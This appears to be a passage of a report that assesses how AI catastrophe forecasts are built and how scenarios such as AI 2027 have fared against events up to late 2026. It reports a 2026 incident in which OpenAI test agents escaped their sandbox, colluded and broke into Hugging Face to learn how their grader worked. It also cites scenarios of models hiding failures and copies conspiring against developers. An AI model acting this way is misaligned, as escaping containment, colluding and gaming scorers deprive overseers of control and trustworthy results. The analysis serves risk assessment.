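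As an invented example, suppose a forecaster puts the chance of extinction at 10% and considers two yes-or-no questions. The first is equally likely to be answered either way, and the answer would move the forecast to 15% or 5%. The second has only a 1% chance of a yes, which would raise the forecast to 60%, while a no would lower it to about 9.5%. The first question removes about 4.5% of the uncertainty and the second only about 2.4%, because the answer to the second will probably be no, which barely changes the forecast.

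The table shows the five questions that eight superforecasters found most informative, along with the best of the popular questions from existing forecasting sites.

| Event | Deadline | Uncertainty removed |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes large-scale deaths and the response is ineffectual | 2050 | 6.3% |
| AI systems stop many people from using their money, voting or moving freely | 2030 | 3.6% |
| Revenue from deep learning, the method behind today's AI, reaches a set level | 2030 | 1.7% |
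| Developers have to disable an AI system that seeks power | 2050 | 1.6% |
| Pathogens that could cause extinction become feasible | 2030 | 1.4% |
| Best question from the forecasting sites | – | 0.3% |

Among questions with a 2030 deadline, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as popular ones from the sites. But even the best question in the table would reduce the uncertainty by only about 6%.

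A separate group of 11 experts, who were much more worried about AI than the superforecasters, also answered some of the questions. Among the questions due to resolve by 2030, they too ranked the one about money, voting and movement first. If the answer to that question were yes, their average estimate of the probability of extinction would roughly double from about 17%. The superforecasters' average started at only 0.25%, but a yes would multiply their estimates by about 13.

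These rankings are fragile. McCaslin and colleagues note that one strong opinion did much to raise the score of that question, and only four to six experts answered each question. To test their first round of screening, they kept a randomly chosen low-scoring question, on whether AI systems would make purchases by themselves. The experts then ranked it second among the questions for 2030, so the screening may have discarded other good ones.

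A question's value of information also doesn't measure how much risk a failure path carries. Revenue from deep learning comes third in the table, presumably because it shows how quickly AI is advancing, but it isn't a failure. A path could carry most of the risk and still have no informative question, for instance if an AI system hid its aims until people could no longer stop it.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* helps explain why sceptics and worried forecasters rank questions differently. In spring 2023, the institute brought together 11 people from each side. The questions that mattered most to the worried group tended to be about alignment research, while the sceptics cared more about questions on lethal technologies and demonstrations of harm. The sceptics typically did not find theoretical arguments persuasive, but said real-world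 evidence would change their estimates.

One question that mattered to both sides was whether METR, which tests AI systems, or a similar group would find by 2030 that AI had developed dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. Several more years of progress without such a finding would make the worried group less worried. Axios reported in 2026 that an OpenAI model had broken out of containment and breached Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The reported incident is closer to the kind of evidence the sceptics wanted than a theoretical argument is, though it happened three years after the two groups met.

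### Weighting experts by their record

A simple average gives every expert equal weight. Roger Cooke, a mathematician who works on risk, developed a method that gives more weight to experts who do well on test questions. The analyst knows the answers to these questions, or soon will, but the experts don't.

For each test question, an expert gives a low, a middle and a high value. The expert should see a 5% chance that the truth is below the low value, a 5% chance that it is above the high value, and an even chance that it is above or below the middle value. Over 20 questions, the truth should fall below the low value once, between the low and middle values nine times, between the middle and high values nine times, and above the high value once.

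The analyst then scores each expert by the probability that a well-calibrated expert would miss this pattern by at least as much by chance. An expert who matches the pattern exactly scores 1. An overconfident expert scores about 0.006 if the truth falls below the low value four times, above the high value four times, and between them six times on each side of the middle value. The analyst multiplies each score by a second one, which rewards narrow ranges, and uses the result as the expert's weight. Analysts often give no weight to anyone whose first score is below a cutoff.

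Unless the overconfident expert's ranges are much more informative, the other expert will determine almost the whole result. In a small panel, such as SaferAI's nine cybersecurity experts, one or two people could get nearly all the weight.

The method works best when the test questions resemble the real ones. An engineer who will judge the chance of a reactor accident can first answer questions about how often pumps and valves fail. There is no set of past AI catastrophes to draw such questions from. An analyst could ask about AI test scores or the number of cyberattacks, but the persuasion tournament gives little reason to think that people who answer these questions well are better judges of long-term risk.

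Waiting to see what happens would do very little to show which experts are right. Suppose one expert puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 1% a year and another puts it at 0.01%. The first estimate implies about a 90% chance of ten years without a catastrophe, and the second implies about 99.9%. Ten such years would therefore favour the second expert by only about 1.1 to 1, even though the estimates differ a hundredfold. A catastrophe would be much stronger evidence for the first expert, but by then it would be too late to act on it.

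Ranking many risks would be even harder. Each of the 24 risks in the Delphi study would need its own test questions, because someone who judges malware well may know little about concentration of power.

Organisers can also score experts as soon as everyone has answered, without waiting for events. *Improving judgments of existential risk* recommends reciprocal scoring, in which top forecasters try to predict one another's judgements. The persuasion tournament used it for long-run questions. But the method rewards forecasters for anticipating what the others will think, so one who notices a dangerous path that most of the group has overlooked could lose points by giving it an accurate probability.

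## How scenarios and lists have fared against events

Nobody can check a ranking of AI catastrophes until one happens, but by December 2026 some of forecasters' claims about smaller, earlier events could be checked. A fair test is whether a list included the type of failure that occurred, and whether a scenario correctly described the chain of events, the actors or the timing.

Lists face an easier test than scenarios. Suppose a well-informed cataloguer would include a given failure 95% of the time and a careless one 90% of the time. Finding the failure on a list is then very weak evidence that the cataloguer was well informed, favouring that view by less than 1.1 to 1. If a well-informed scenario writer would describe the right chain of events 20% of the time and a careless one 2% of the time, a correct chain favours the view that the writer was well informed by 10 to 1. A wrong chain favours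 the view that the writer was careless by only about 1.2 to 1, because even well-informed writers usually get the chain wrong.

### Kokotajlo's forecast from 2021

Almost four years before *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo used the same method to write a shorter story, *What 2026 looks like* (2021). It covers 2022 to 2026, and he expected the real world to depart from it quickly. Collier went through the results with him in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026* (2026) and found the story "frighteningly accurate".

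| Prediction | Year in the story | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| The US and China fight over chips, with export controls | 2024 | The US restricted exports in late 2022 |
| New factories ease the chip shortage | 2024 | The shortage got worse, and nearly all the new factories were late |
| AI systems play the board game Diplomacy as well as human experts | 2025 | An AI system called Cicero did so in 2022, against people who didn't know it was an AI |
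| Researchers tempt AI systems to misbehave, then argue about the results | 2025 | This happened often |
| AI assistants become useful for serious work | 2026 | They did |
| Propaganda and censorship by AI split the internet into rival territories | 2026 | There is little sign of this |

More than a year before ChatGPT came out, Kokotajlo also predicted training runs costing more than $100 million and AI systems that reason by writing notes to themselves. In *Introducing AI 2027*, Scott Alexander writes that Kokotajlo got everything right, then lists exceptions, including the dates for export controls and Diplomacy. Alexander is not a neutral judge, because he helped write *AI 2027*, but Collier's interview supports most of his verdict.

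Sometimes Kokotajlo correctly predicted an outcome but not how it would come about. He thought developers would create AI agents by training language models to play games such as Diplomacy, but developers trained them on coding, mathematics and web research instead. Readers could ignore this mistake if they only wanted to know when agents would arrive, but not if they wanted to know what habits the agents would pick up in training.

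The mistaken prediction about propaganda matters more for identifying failure paths, because propaganda was the main danger in the story. Kokotajlo described political campaigns training AI systems to change people's opinions, which left the American government close to paralysis. He told Collier that he had basically got this wrong, then added that the influence might be as large as he had predicted without anyone noticing. That is possible, but a prediction that could come true unnoticed is very hard to score. Anyone who used the story as a guide in 2021 would have learned a lot about where the technology was going, but would probably have prepared for the wrong harm.

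### AI 2027 after 20 months

The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (February 2026) estimates that progress on measurable predictions was about 65% as fast as AI 2027 forecast. At that rate, a change expected to take a year would take about 18 months. Most of the scenario's descriptive predictions were on schedule. In August, the project graded the scenario again and raised its estimate to between 70% and 90%. The table combines results from both reviews.

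| Prediction in *AI 2027* | Outcome |
|---|---|
| 85% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software, by mid-2025 | 74.5% |
| Leading company's yearly revenue reaches $18 billion in 2025 | About $20 billion |
| Leading company is worth $500 billion by June 2025 | OpenAI reached this by October |
| Leading company is 3 to 9 months ahead of its rivals | The top US companies are within about 2 months of one another |
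| AI takes over much of the coding at AI companies in early 2026 | "Very on-point", according to the authors |
| China begins nationalising its AI research in mid-2026 | No sign of it by August |
| The best Chinese models are about 6 months behind | About 7 months |

The authors graded their own work, but in February they chose the method that gave the lower score. A simple average of the 15 predictions gave 75%, but 7 of them were about computing power, so they averaged by category instead. The higher grade in August is harder to interpret because by then they had dropped some old predictions, including those for mid-2025 benchmark scores, where progress had been slow. An outside review from autumn 2025, *Checking in on AI-2027*, put events only about a month behind the story but acknowledged that the predictions due by then were the easiest to verify.

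Other forecasters made some of the same mistakes. Respondents to a survey on AI progress in 2025 expected a top score of 88% on SWE-bench Verified by the end of the year, but the best system got 81%. They also underestimated the leading companies' combined revenue by about half, according to the AI Futures Project. *AI 2027* was therefore no worse than the survey on software and seems to have been better on revenue, although it forecast the revenue of only one company.

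The story's central prediction is that AI will speed up AI research. In August, the group that wrote the story rated this prediction well behind schedule. By November, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) put it five months ahead. The new rating relied on METR's estimate that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it had historically, with perhaps 80% of the increase due to AI. The group's August model had given an effect that large less than a 4% chance. The 2025 story thus seems to have been closer on this point than a quantified model the same group published more than a year later. But METR would not have been surprised by any overall speed-up from 1.3 to 3 times, so another revision could easily change the rating.

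The group's forecasts for the next steps have also shifted, moving later during 2025 and earlier in 2026. Everyone who wrote the November update now expects AI systems that outperform human AI researchers to arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz agrees with the move to earlier dates but puts the chance of their 2027 forecast coming true below 50%.

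### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its AI agents could find and exploit weaknesses in software. The agents were supposed to work separately, without internet access. Some got past these restrictions and broke into Hugging Face's systems and part of OpenAI's own research infrastructure. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that the agents, which were running with reduced safeguards, acted against the goals of their assigned tasks.

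Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 agents had communicated with one another and that about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Many had unintentionally been given impossible tasks and wanted to pass anyway. They seem to have attacked mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers. They wrongly believed the scorer would check whether they had solved each task in the intended way.

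Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI and read the agents' private reasoning, so their report is unusually good evidence about the agents' motives. However, they had to use often unreliable AI systems for much of the reading, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report. Their conclusion about motive covers the attack on Hugging Face but not the later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems, which was outside the investigation.

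The catalogues include this type of failure. The Repository has subdomains for dangerous capabilities, AI systems that pursue their own goals, and risks from many AI systems interacting, and the European Code lists loss of control and cyber offence. But the break-in fits under several of these headings at once, and its most unusual feature, the cooperation, falls under a subject that only 7% of the Repository's frameworks covered.

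Scenario writers had described some parts of what happened. In *AI 2027*, the AI system of late 2025 is a good hacker, and in a few staged tests it hides evidence of failure to get better ratings. In autumn 2027, copies of Agent-4 work together against their developer, but their aim is to control their successor. Neither *AI 2027* nor the 2021 story has separate agents finding one another and cooperating to learn how their testers will score them.

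*AI 2027* also dated the danger of escape too late. In the scenario, OpenBrain's safety team finds in January 2027 that an AI system could break into servers, copy itself and avoid detection if it escaped. The real agents escaped six months earlier, though nobody has shown that they could have survived and spread this way. The scenario also has OpenBrain improve its security enough by mid-2026 to resist criminal gangs and disgruntled employees. The AI Futures Project doubts that OpenAI and Anthropic deserve the same security rating, because neither is yet secure against its own AI agents.

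Nobody had ranked this failure highly. Its ranking in the survey by Saeri and colleagues depends on which category it is placed in. Dangerous capabilities had the highest estimated chance of catastrophe, while multi-agent risks were not among the five most severe. The experts were judging catastrophes, so a break-in on this scale doesn't show that they were wrong. SaferAI's nine models of cybercrime all start with a human attacker, so none of them covers a group of agents that nobody had told to attack.

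The incident surprised even specialists such as Ajeya Cotra, one of the three investigators, whose forecasts of computing costs Kokotajlo had used for his 2021 story. She titled her account *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* and described the incident as a major warning shot.

### The rise in attacks that everyone expected

The growth of AI-assisted cybercrime in autumn 2026 was much less surprising. Commenting on the Hugging Face case in July, OpenAI said it expected intrusions by AI agents to become more common, Cyber Daily reported. CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026) reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had seen a marked increase since September. In Japan, the privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, compared with fewer than 200 a month in spring,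 according to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026). The daily rate rose roughly eightfold, though nobody knows how many of those attacks used AI.

Nearly every method named cyberattacks as a risk, from the Repository to the AI Futures Project's games. This took little foresight, since criminals were already attacking computers and AI systems were getting better at programming. *AI 2027* does less well on timing. Its section on late 2026 covers jobs, share prices and military contracts but includes no crime wave.

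SaferAI's quantified models can be checked in more detail because they estimate each factor separately. The British agency described attacks that were faster, cheaper and more persistent but not new in kind. This sounds like growth in the number of attempts, and SaferAI's human experts had predicted more of that growth than its language model had. It also suggests that the team's preference for familiar types of attack was sensible for ordinary crime, although that preference would have excluded something like the Hugging Face break-in. One agency's description can't confirm any of the models' numbers.

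### How far to trust the record

These cases are too few to show which method is better. Both narrative scenarios come from Kokotajlo or a team he leads, and people pay attention to the 2021 story partly because its predictions turned out well. If 30 people had written such stories and each had a 5% chance of doing as well by luck, the chance of at least one success would be 79%. Kokotajlo challenged critics to produce an equally detailed forecast from 2021 that was more accurate. That is a fair reply to anyone who mocks his mistakes, but it doesn't show how much of his success was luck.

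It is easy to match a scenario to an event in hindsight. Before anyone outside OpenAI knew who was responsible, Hugging Face said the intrusion fitted the "agentic attacker" scenario that the industry had been forecasting, according to Cyber Daily. The attacker turned out to be a set of agents taking a test. If a scenario still seems to fit after the actor and the motive have changed, it is little more informative than a heading on a list. Forecasters could prevent this by writing down in advance what would count as a match, as the AI Futures Project partly did by publishing numbers.

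None of these events was a catastrophe of the kind the forecasters are trying to rank, which is the most serious limit of this evidence. Kokotajlo told Collier that his 2021 story covered the move from systems that predict text to agents that can act, while *AI 2027* has to predict several further changes, including large organisations of agents and AI systems that keep learning. His success with the earlier steps is some evidence for his judgement about the later ones, but he accepts that each new layer of speculation makes a story less likely.

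In *AI 2027*, the confrontation over Agent-4 doesn't happen until autumn 2027. Lifland and colleagues want the whole industry to pause before then. If the industry did pause, the scenario would be wrong about 2027, possibly because people had taken it seriously.
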